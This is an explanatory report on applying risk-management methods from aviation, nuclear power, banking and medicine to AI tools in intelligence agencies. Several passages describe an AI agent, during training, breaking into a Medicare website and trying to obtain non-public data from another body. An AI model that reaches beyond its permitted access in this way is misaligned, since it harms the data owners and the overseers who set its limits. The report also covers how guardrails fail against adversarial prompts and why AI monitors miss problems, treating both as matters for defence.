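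Well-written output may make this worse. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which people who had fluent AI assistance felt strongly that they understood, but learned the least. Asking the AI to explain itself doesn't reliably help. Explanations can increase overreliance, and they reduce it only when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. An explanation that links to the original intercepted message might therefore help, while a persuasive paragraph about the suspect's motives might do harm. Making people record their own decision before they see the AI's also reduces overreliance.

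Whether a system meets its threshold can depend on how many of its mistakes human reviewers catch. Suppose the watchlist tool proposes 400 innocent people per million, and the agency's limit is 50. If reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes, 40 innocent people per million end up on the list and the system passes. If they catch only half, 200 do and the system fails.

Boeing made this kind of error about pilots with the 737 MAX. An agency could be as pessimistic about its reviewers as nuclear engineers are about operators, and assume a low catch rate until it has measured the real one. It can measure the rate by slipping known mistakes into the reviewers' queue. It should also compare the effort of approving a name with the effort of rejecting one. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a written justification, the form biases reviewers toward approval.

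### Monitoring: the system that somebody approved is not the one in use

Most approvals apply to a system as it was when it was reviewed. NCSC-IE warns that an AI system's behaviour can change afterwards through model updates, new data and changes in how people use it, so it can develop weaknesses it didn't have at the time. The Irish survey also found that few public bodies had monitoring designed for AI.

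Suppose the agency plants 10 known messages a day to test the classifier and its second check, which together should miss 0.6% of them. The supplier then updates the underlying model, and the miss rate triples to 1.8%. The expected number of planted messages missed in a month rises from about 2 to about 5. If five misses in a month set off an alarm, the agency has roughly a 63% chance of noticing the change in the first month. While the miss rate is still 0.6%, it will get a false alarm about once every two years.

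Running the new version on 5,000 stored messages before switching to it would be much quicker. The old version would miss about 30 of them and the new one about 90, so the agency would know the same day that the new version was worse. But the agency can do this only if the supplier lets it hold back the update. For American agencies, the June 2026 memorandum's ban on material changes without government approval should help.

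Changes in the messages are harder to detect, because nobody announces them. If suspects switch to new slang, the classifier will miss messages that use it but still do as well as before on 5,000 old messages, so somebody has to keep collecting fresh examples.

Medicine handles updates best, since a change control plan sets the tests a new version must pass before the maker may release it. Banking's practice of comparing predictions with recent outcomes is more useful when a system's surroundings change. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that tests before release remain necessary but can no longer be the main means of control. It wants more weight on gradual release, live data on system behaviour, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

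The Medicare case supports this view. Monitoring would have caught the break-in. OpenAI eventually discovered it by checking records of past runs, so the evidence had existed since June. The agent had already tried to get non-public data from another Australian body, and if a monitor had stopped the run then, the agent would not have reached the Medicare site. A review before release could not have helped, because the model was still in training.

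Live monitoring might still have failed. With billions of runs, other software has to do most of the monitoring, and if that software is a similar model, it may share the agent's blind spots. Several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are also weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Restricting the agent's internet access, which belongs to the treatment step, would have been more reliable because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest tests, then tightened controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them.

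### What NIST's proof establishes

Even if neither the model nor its users change, attackers keep learning. This is the subject of the proof that NIST announced in June 2026, which its scientist Apostol Vassilev published in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*. NIST summarises the result as showing that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. (A guardrail is a rule or filter that stops an AI system from doing something its owner has forbidden, and an adversarial prompt is an input designed to get past one.)

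Vassilev treats every prompt as a string of characters and every guardrail as a "checker", a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. He then adapts a version of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. The argument runs as follows:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make a longer one by adding a harmless sentence about the weather.
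2. Take the statement "no program of n bits or fewer can print this prompt". There are only so many programs of that length, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose a checker could verify the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that goes through prompts and proofs until the checker accepts one, and prints that prompt.
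4. This program would be short, because the only part that grows is the number n itself, and writing down a number takes few bits. A million, for example, takes 20. For a large enough n, the program would be shorter than n bits.
5. A short program would then have printed a prompt that no short program can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement.

There are therefore truths about forbidden prompts that no checker can establish. Vassilev concludes that some forbidden prompts will get past any policy. That conclusion goes further than the five steps, because the unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to print the prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that. A filter could also refuse everything it can't prove harmless. A system that accepted only ten fixed commands would be very hard to trick, but users couldn't converse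 freely with it. The conclusion is best read as applying to systems that let people write freely and block only what they recognise as bad.

Real systems limit the length of a prompt, so a complete list of bad prompts exists in principle. Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for this case and points out that testing every possible prompt would take more resources than Earth has.

Practical evidence supports the same conclusion. Vassilev cites a 2025 study in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. NIST also contrasts AI with ordinary software, where unknown flaws have been hard to find and exploit, and often only governments could afford to look for them. AI systems take input in human language, which gives attackers practically unlimited ways to disguise a request.

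This is why NIST rejects what it calls a "one and done" model of security. A one-off approval covers only the guardrails in place and the attacks known at the time. Attackers can keep searching, and once they find a flaw in one company's system, they usually soon try it on others with the same weakness. NIST recommends that organisations employ teams to look for new attacks, update the guardrails whenever they find one, and prepare to limit the damage and recover when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make the search too expensive for attackers, not to make success impossible. This is consistent with the proof, which doesn't provide a method for finding the prompts that work.

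The argument covers only deliberate attacks, though. As far as anyone has reported, nobody tricked OpenAI's agent into breaking into the Medicare site.

### Are these only differences of degree?

A sceptic could reply that none of this is new. Nobody can list every fault in a large conventional program or give its failure rate, which is why aviation regulators don't try. Software suppliers have released overnight updates for decades. Human staff are even less predictable. An employer has no blueprint of how a new recruit's mind works, and the recruit can misbehave in countless ways, behaves better when an inspector visits, and tends to believe a confident colleague. Agencies manage these risks by vetting people, limiting what each person can see, requiring two signatures and auditing the records, rather than with fault trees.

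Much of the evidence supports the sceptic's view that people have similar flaws. Kohli applied the same measure of independence to human annotators, who scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on three sets of questions, while the nine models scored between 2.2 and 2.5. This suggests that people also share errors, though fewer than the models do. The comparison may make people look better than they are, because other people's opinions defined the right answers. Vassilev says that AI systems and people face similar limits on what they can prove. *Trusting the Tool* uses research on automation bias to find out whether a language model that looks for security flaws relies too heavily on its own tools.

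If these are mostly differences of degree, agencies can adapt methods they already have. Limited access, separate approval and audits all make sense for an AI agent. OpenAI's agent would have done no harm in Australia if the company had treated it as a skilled but unvetted contractor and kept it off the open internet.

But some differences of degree are large enough to make the old methods fail. Suppose an agency has 1,000 analysts, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking a file in any year. It can expect about one leak a year and investigate each one. Now suppose it has 1,000 copies of one agent, all with the same flaw, and attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding that flaw in any year. The average is still one leak a year, but almost every year has none, and in the rare year when attackers find the flaw, all 1,000 copies leak at once. The agency could learn very little from a long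 clean record, and auditing one copy after the leak would be too late to protect the other 999. Human staff can also share a weakness, such as one caused by a bad training course, but they also differ in ways that identical copies don't.

Rare events also become likely at large scale. Aviation regulators accept a rate of about one per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure. OpenAI's security team was searching through billions of runs, so it should expect to find a few instances of a fault that occurs once in a billion runs.

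A supplier can replace an organisation's language model overnight, but nobody can replace the judgement of its whole staff that quickly. Conventional software can also change overnight, but engineers can compare the old and new code line by line to see what is different. They learn almost nothing about how a new version of a language model will behave by comparing its internal numbers with the old ones, so they have to test it again.

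## How well have AI developers adopted methods from other industries?

Intelligence agencies mostly use AI models built by other organisations. An agency can keep an AI agent off the internet, but it can't supervise the agent's training or stop the developer from releasing a dangerous model to everyone else. It depends on the developer's own risk management for both. Most leading developers describe theirs in a public policy, usually called a frontier safety framework, which focuses on catastrophes such as biological weapons, large cyber attacks and loss of control over an AI system.

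### Matching safeguards to capabilities

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that the early policies mostly ignored the literature on risk management. They proposed an alternative that draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It has four parts: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance.

A developer starts with published lists of risks and may drop one only if scientists agree that it is negligible or doesn't apply. Testers then look for risks that aren't on the lists. For the most serious risks, the developer writes out every step leading from the model's capability to the harm, much as a nuclear analyst draws an event tree.

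Analysis is the most distinctive part. The developer sets a "risk tolerance" (a risk threshold) and translates it into two measurable indicators. A "key risk indicator" is a proxy for the danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A "key control indicator" is a measure of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests they block. When a model's score reaches a set level, its safeguards must reach a corresponding level.

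Suppose a developer will tolerate one AI-assisted attack on a power grid every 100 years, and 20 criminal groups a year try to use its models for one. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a group succeeds if nothing stops it using the model | 0.5% | 5% |
| Attacks per year without safeguards | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of groups the safeguards must stop | 90% | 99% |

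If the developer's best safeguards stop only 95% of the groups, the stronger model would allow an attack every 20 years. Under the proposal, the developer must then halt development until it has better safeguards.

Risk treatment includes security to prevent theft of the model, filters and customer checks to prevent misuse, and evidence that a model able to do harm won't do it. Campos and colleagues admit that nobody could yet provide strong evidence of the last kind for language models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, an April 2026 review, leaves out two of ISO's treatment options, transferring a risk and accepting it, because neither reduces the harm.

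The governance structure resembles a bank's. A senior manager owns each risk, and a chief risk officer challenges the managers' decisions without making them. A board committee oversees both, and auditors check that the process works. Campos and colleagues want most of this work finished before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure to meet a release date. They also want monitoring during training, which is when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare website.

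The method depends on the first row of the table, which requires knowing how much a given test score raises the chance of an attack. The authors' example is fictional, and they concede that such links are still hard to establish. They would prefer regulators to set the risk tolerance, as aviation regulators do, but no regulator has done so for frontier models.

### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, the French non-profit behind this proposal, then turned it into a marking scheme. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) scored the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI on 65 criteria, each marked from 0% to 100%. The four parts count equally, and within each part the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered most. A firm promise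 scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best policy on every criterion would have scored 54%, a figure called the "peer ceiling".

| Part | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
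| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

Stelling and colleagues call analysis and evaluation the weakest part of AI companies' risk management. Risk identification has a slightly lower median score, but the averages are almost identical, so the highest scores in each area are more informative. Companies could greatly improve their governance by copying each other or any large bank, but they can't do the same for analysis because no one in the industry does it well.

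No company stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. xAI came fairly close by naming the harm it wanted to avoid, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of attack, but it didn't say how likely such an attack could be before the company would stop. Nor did any company set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as the 90% or 99% in the power-grid example.

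Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for looking for unknown risks, which is a serious gap because nobody can list all the possible uses of their models. Seven scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic was the only company to describe a senior risk officer in any detail.

Several companies also judged their risk relative to their competitors'. If five developers sell equally dangerous models, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would achieve little, because criminals would use the other four. But if all five reason this way, all five models stay on sale. Aircraft manufacturers can't use this argument, because regulators apply the same limit to all of them.

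SaferAI has several conflicts of interest. It graded companies against its own proposal, and the proposal and the assessment share three authors. Low scores also help it argue for its methods. It had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its policy, and G42 then came third overall and second for governance. SaferAI discloses its work for G42 and publishes a reason for every score, so readers can check the grading.

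A more basic limitation is that the scores cover what companies promise, and companies may do more or less than that. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without the report on test results that its policy had led people to expect. The choice of evidence also affects the rankings. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

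### What has changed since

The most recent broad comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on AI, had experts grade nine companies. Anthropic got a C+ (2.66 out of 4), and OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). These grades also cover matters such as technical risk assessment and transparency, so they can't show whether SaferAI's percentages would have gone up or down.

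The reviewers found that five leading companies had published fuller policies as legal deadlines approached, but some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clarity about who makes decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development near specified danger levels, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

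Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, after SaferAI had scored the previous version. It had promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now argues that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. The argument has some force, since a pause by one company does little if its rivals carry on. The five developers above also reasoned this way, which suggests that companies will tend not to keep voluntary limits once those limits start to hurt them.

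Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives outsiders more to read by providing for regular "Risk Reports", with rules for redactions and outside review. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months.

### From a test score to a sum of money

Filling in the first row of the power-grid table requires turning a test score into a probability. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for one step of a cyber attack in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. In that step, a criminal gang that has already tricked its way into a large company creates and installs malicious software. Forecasters had estimated the gang's chance of success without AI at 25%.

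The researchers chose five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. The fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, cybersecurity experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that task were the hardest one its AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise it.

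The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025 and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the whole set. If nothing else changed, the gang would succeed 1.2 to 1.4 times as often with the early 2025 models and 1.6 to 2.6 times as often with a model that could solve the whole set. But only seven experts answered every question, they disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

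A larger study followed in December. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack from start to finish. One covers skilled gangs that steal and encrypt the files of small and medium-sized businesses, then demand a ransom. The starting point is an estimate of the harm without AI:

| Factor | Estimate |
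|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 |
| Attacks per gang per year | 200 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 6.4% |
| Cost of each successful attack | $0.8 million |
| **Expected harm per year** | **About $102 million** |

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at each step of the attack. Spreading from one computer to the rest of the victim's network, for example, works 65% of the time. If a model that does well on Cybench raised this to 75%, the whole attack's chance of success would rise to about 7.4% and the expected harm to about $118 million.

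To estimate how much AI changes each number, the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made about 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. A computer then drew thousands of random values from their ranges to show how uncertain the total was.

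This took so much work that the experts assessed only the ransom scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. AI increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to reduce the harm in the other two, which the researchers attribute partly to the imaginary experts' overly narrow ranges.

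### Is this false precision?

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and the figure of 200 attacks per gang shows why. They estimated it in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200 because they trusted the first method most. Their plausible range runs from 75 to 500. Across that range, the expected harm varies from $38 million to $256 million a year, even before accounting for AI. In the ransom scenario, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases the harm was sometimes more than ten times the language model's.

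One fair criticism is that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks like a measurement. Miller argues that industry should stop using predicted risks for much the same reason. A company that wanted to release a model could also get the answer it wanted by choosing certain experts, or by using the figure of 150 instead of 400.

The researchers reply that published numbers let experts find out exactly where they disagree. Two people can both call a risk "severe" and never discover that one expects ten attacks a year and the other a thousand. This is a good argument for the individual estimates, but a much weaker one for using the total as a limit. For example, if a model mainly helps gangs to spread through a network, businesses know which defence to strengthen, even if the $102 million is badly wrong. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study had the same strengths and weaknesses.

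Touzet and colleagues, most of whom also work at SaferAI, would supplement risk estimates with hard guarantees against the worst outcomes. Under one arrangement they describe, developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits they have set in advance. The audit would make it harder for a company to pick convenient estimates.

Hard guarantees suit the worst outcomes because those are the hardest to estimate. Murray and colleagues, for example, admit that their method handles rare, extremely costly attacks poorly. But a developer can guarantee less than an agency can. Although it can isolate its training computers from outside networks, it has no comparable way to guarantee that none of its millions of customers will misuse a released model.

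### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British regulators have required them for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator decides whether to accept it.

According to Stelling and colleagues, the developer of a frontier model can argue that the model is unable to do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it from doing so, or that it is unlikely to try. A company that wants to show that an AI agent won't leak an agency's case files could hardly argue that the agent is unable to copy a file, but it could argue that the agent has no route to an outside network. It could support this with a diagram of the network and the results of attempts to get a file out.

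Touzet and colleagues point out that safety cases don't try to cover every path to harm or estimate how likely each one is. For example, the agent's safety case might never mention that an employee could print the agent's output and take it home. They therefore want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases, and warn against replacing risk models with safety cases.

Leveson, the engineer who distrusts predictions from past data, makes the more fundamental criticism that safety cases invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. The crash of a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft in 2006, which killed all 14 people on board, supports her argument. The Nimrod had a recent safety case, but an official review found that it had missed the danger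 that caused the crash. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had been in service for decades.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one, and that a good one includes the strongest reasons to doubt it. Some engineers call these reasons "defeaters" and require an answer to each one. The Nimrod review recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases" to encourage more scepticism.

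The reply is convincing when an independent reviewer looks for reasons to doubt the case and can reject it. AI developers mostly lack such a reviewer. None of the twelve companies that SaferAI scored had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

OpenAI's policy referred to safety cases when SaferAI scored it. Under that policy, an internal group advised OpenAI's leaders on safety, but the leaders could make decisions without it. A board committee could review those decisions, and the board could reverse them. If this is still the arrangement, the board is the main check on a safety case that OpenAI's leaders want to believe.

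### What the law makes developers publish

Until recently a developer could rewrite or ignore its safety policy without legal consequences. Lawmakers in Europe and three American states have begun to change that.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria and a report on each model. The public may see only a summary.

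California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which must also cover models they use only internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how much outsiders were involved. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear, and a vague promise is hard to break. This gives companies a reason to write "may" instead of "will". xAI had already made that change in several places in August 2025.

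From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

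### What a government buyer can learn

An agency choosing between two developers' models for its analysts can learn from the published frameworks which dangerous abilities each company tests for, who can stop a release, and whether outsiders check the work. It can also compare old and new versions of a framework. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced the names of its safety councils with "appropriate governance function" between two versions of its policy, so an agency might reasonably ask who now makes the decision.

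Published incident reports would be useful too, but the legal definitions of a reportable incident are narrow. Most of the incidents that California requires companies to report involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The Medicare break-in hurt nobody and probably wouldn't have qualified.

The larger gap is that all these documents concern catastrophes. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model that puts 400 innocent travellers on a watchlist falls far below that threshold, so its developer could comply with every one of these laws without measuring the error.

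Even the results on catastrophic risks may not apply to the agency's version, because developers usually test their safeguards on the product they sell to the public. An agency that wants a model to look for weaknesses in foreign networks may need a version with some of those safeguards switched off.

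## What could an intelligence AI framework take from each field?

Intelligence agencies can borrow methods from the older fields to measure errors that their AI suppliers never tested for. But those fields developed their methods where outsiders could inspect the work and accidents became public, which is seldom true of intelligence agencies.

### What is different about intelligence work

Secrecy limits who can check a system. After an airliner crashes, investigators publish a report that every airline can read. If a classified tool points analysts to the wrong person, that person and other agencies that use the tool may never find out. Outsiders can't test the tool, but they can still study the rules. The University of Virginia's *U.S. Intelligence Community Data Policy and AI Risk Matrix* (2026) accompanies a report that uses assessed risk to rank unresolved problems in how intelligence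 agencies govern their data. This could help officials decide which policy gap to close first.

Opponents also attack these systems on purpose. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that hackers broke into an unclassified CIA and ODNI system in November 2026, though one source said that classified systems were unaffected. Nuclear engineers can learn a lot from past failure rates because how often a water pump fails doesn't depend on what a foreign government wants. An intelligence agency can learn less from its own past failure rates, and publishing its test results might show attackers which weaknesses to target.

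In intelligence, missing a real threat and reporting a false one are both grave mistakes. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a 2019 paper that ODNI later released, traces today's analytic standards to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which analysts failed to stop in time, and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which described a threat that largely didn't exist. Aircraft designers rarely face this problem, because a stronger wing costs money but doesn't endanger anyone. Medicine is closer, since a test that catches more disease usually raises more false alarms. An agency therefore needs one limit on missed threats and another on wrongful suspicion, because staff could meet either limit alone by ignoring the other kind of error.

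Delay can also do harm. Keeping a reactor switched off loses electricity, but an intelligence agency that doesn't use a good warning tool may miss an attack. British standards require intelligence assessments to be comprehensive, and Hughes and colleagues argue that refusing to use AI could breach them if AI finds things that other methods can't. They also cite an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that AI could save an analyst more than 45 days a year. Deloitte sells technology advice to governments, so the estimate may be too high, but even half that saving would be substantial.

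### How AI output becomes an intelligence judgement

*Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), better known as Directive 203, requires American intelligence analysts to express likelihood using one of two sets of standard terms. ODNI discourages mixing the two.

| Likelihood | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
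| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. Analysts usually grade it as low, moderate or high. Directive 203 forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst might write that an invasion is likely, then add in a new sentence that she has moderate confidence because her only source is an intercepted call.

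This system had problems before AI. According to the National Intelligence University, the directive never defined the confidence levels. Agencies disagreed about the criteria, and most reports seemed to default to "moderate". An AI tool that writes "moderate confidence" in every draft would therefore look normal.

Hughes and colleagues studied what happens when AI contributes to such judgements. Between June 2023 and January 2024 they reviewed the literature, held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and other government staff, and ran an exercise with 16 senior British officials. The officials had to respond to a fictional threat to an election, using invented output from a plausible classifier.

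The officials scrutinised the AI's findings much more closely than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why, and saw its findings as a reason to investigate, but not enough to justify drastic action. All of them wanted corroboration from sources they could interpret. Officials with technical knowledge dominated the discussion, and one of the others admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide.

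This is almost the opposite of automation bias. According to the study, the officials may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching them. They also had time to discuss a single finding. An analyst with 105 flagged messages to read before the end of the day might be less demanding. The study doesn't cover attacks on the AI itself, so it can't show how officials would react if they suspected an enemy had tampered with the classifier.

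For ordinary use, Hughes and colleagues suggest simplifying the technical details in stages. Analysts would see a tool's error rates and where its training data came from. They would reduce these to measures of accuracy and past consistency, then to a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help them choose the final wording. Senior readers would usually learn only that AI had played a part, with a technical annex available.

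A single rating is convenient, but it describes the tool rather than any particular claim. The message classifier catches 98% of important messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, so it would probably get a good rating. But only about 5 of the 105 messages it flags each day matter, so a flagged message has about a 4.7% chance of being important, or "almost no chance" in Directive 203's terms. An analyst who mistook the 98% for that chance would write "almost certain".

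Other evidence can greatly change the answer. Suppose an informant's tip has given one message a 20% chance of being important, or odds of 1 to 4. A flag multiplies the odds by 98, because the classifier is 98 times as likely to flag an important message as a harmless one. The odds become 98 to 4, or about 96%, and "almost certain" is now correct. But if the classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless messages from people like this sender, the probability is only about 71%, or "likely". The officials were right to ask for corroboration, and they should also ask whether anyone has tested the tool on similar cases.

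### Which methods fit?

| Method | Main source | Does it fit? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed severe scenarios | Nuclear power | As it is | Cleared staff can run the tests in secret, without any failure statistics |
| Independent validation | Banking, submarines | Needs adapting | Few outsiders have the clearances, so most reviewers would have to come from other agencies |
| Named risk acceptance | Cybersecurity | As it is | Agencies already have officials who sign for security risks, and can use the same procedure for errors |
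| Pre-approved changes | Medicine | Needs adapting | No outside regulator approves the plan, and attackers may force quicker changes |
| Quantified thresholds | Aviation | Needs adapting | They suit errors that an agency can count, in pairs, but not rare leaks |
| Public reporting | Aviation, medicine | Does not fit | Details could expose sources or help attackers, though yearly totals could be public |

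Independent validation is the hardest of these to adapt. If the NSA tests the CIA's tools and the CIA tests the NSA's, each has a reason to be lenient. ODNI could reduce this problem by choosing the reviewers itself and showing their reports to the congressional intelligence committees. Under the arrangement Hughes and colleagues propose for Britain, a central programme would check that each model meets minimum standards in areas such as security and robustness, and each agency would then decide whether the model suits a particular job. The agency's method for deciding would also need accreditation. The people deciding would know the job but would also want the tool, so the accreditors would have to examine actual decisions as well as procedures.

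To use pre-approved changes, an intelligence agency would need someone other than the FDA to approve the plan for them. The reviewers who validated the tool could do this, as long as they do so before the agency sees any results from the new version.

### Aviation's confidential reports

Intelligence agencies can't publish accident reports as aviation does, but aviation also has a confidential system for learning from mistakes that cause no accident. In December 1974 the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic controller, descended too early and flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) describes how a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

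The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were unlikely to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. Anyone may report a hazard or a mistake, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators.

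Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing sign and taxis onto the wrong runway, but nobody is hurt. Her report would go through these steps:

1. She sends NASA an account of what happened. A strip on the form has her name and telephone number.
2. Two aviation experts read it within three days. If the sign looks dangerous, NASA alerts the people who can fix it, without naming her.
3. NASA's staff may telephone her to find out why she misread the sign.
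4. NASA stamps the strip and returns it to her as a receipt. It keeps no copy.
5. Staff remove anything else that could identify her or her airline, then add the report to a public database.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the limits of this protection. The FAA promises not to use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of the mistake in another way, for example from a controller, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been unintentional. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to fly. The FAA must not have found her in violation in the previous five years. And she must show that she sent NASA a report within ten days, which she can do with the stamped strip. Reports about accidents and crimes get no protection, and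 NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

The system has received more than two million reports, according to NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, and Hooey counted over 6,800 safety alerts and notices by 2021. The FAA states that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The counts of reports and alerts don't show how many accidents the system has prevented. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports about a hazard also doesn't reliably show how common it is. The reports are most useful for explaining why a mistake happened, which a pilot who has nothing to fear from reporting can do better than a flight recorder.

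NASA can't make anyone act on a report. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that NASA stays out of enforcement and doesn't demand fixes, because people would report less if they thought it was taking sides.

### What would a classified version need?

NASA ran into part of this problem after the September 2001 attacks, when it received more reports about aviation security and found them too sensitive for its normal process. According to Connell, NASA proposed a separate system with stronger protections. Hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs copied the aviation model more easily, partly because a law already shielded their safety data from lawsuits.

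A classified reporting system would first need a recipient that staff trust. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, reports that naming NASA in law as the recipient of aviation reports helped build trust. For intelligence, one candidate is ODNI's Analytic Ombuds, who already hears analysts' concerns about bias or political pressure in confidence. Analysts from other agencies normally have to complain internally first, but can go directly to the ombuds if they think their own agency won't protect their identity. The office would need technical staff to investigate AI failures, and someone else would still have to receive reports about ODNI's own tools. An inspector general would be a worse choice because people who want to admit a mistake won't take it to an investigator.

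Hiding a reporter's identity would be harder in intelligence than in aviation. If only four officers work on a programme, removing a name from a report does little to conceal who wrote it. Agencies also log what people type into their AI tools, so a manager could search the logs for whoever had the problem. The rules would have to forbid such searches, and the recipient of the report would have to remove the programme's name as well as the person's.

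The system should protect only honest mistakes. EPIC's *ODNI Report on Intelligence Agencies Data Purchases Underscores Urgency of Reform* describes agents who abused sensitive databases to look up love interests, racial justice protesters and politicians. Someone who does that shouldn't escape punishment by reporting it. A harder case would be one where an analyst's AI agent searches Americans' messages without permission because she worded a request badly. The agency could promise not to discipline her, but it would still have to tell its overseers about the search.

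The framework should also specify who sees a report besides its recipient. The recipient could keep the full version, while every agency that uses the same model gets a shorter one, such as "this version drops the word 'not' when translating this dialect". That sentence reveals no target or source, but it would be enough to warn an agency in TWA's position. The supplier could often see the shorter version too, and the public could get yearly totals by type of failure.

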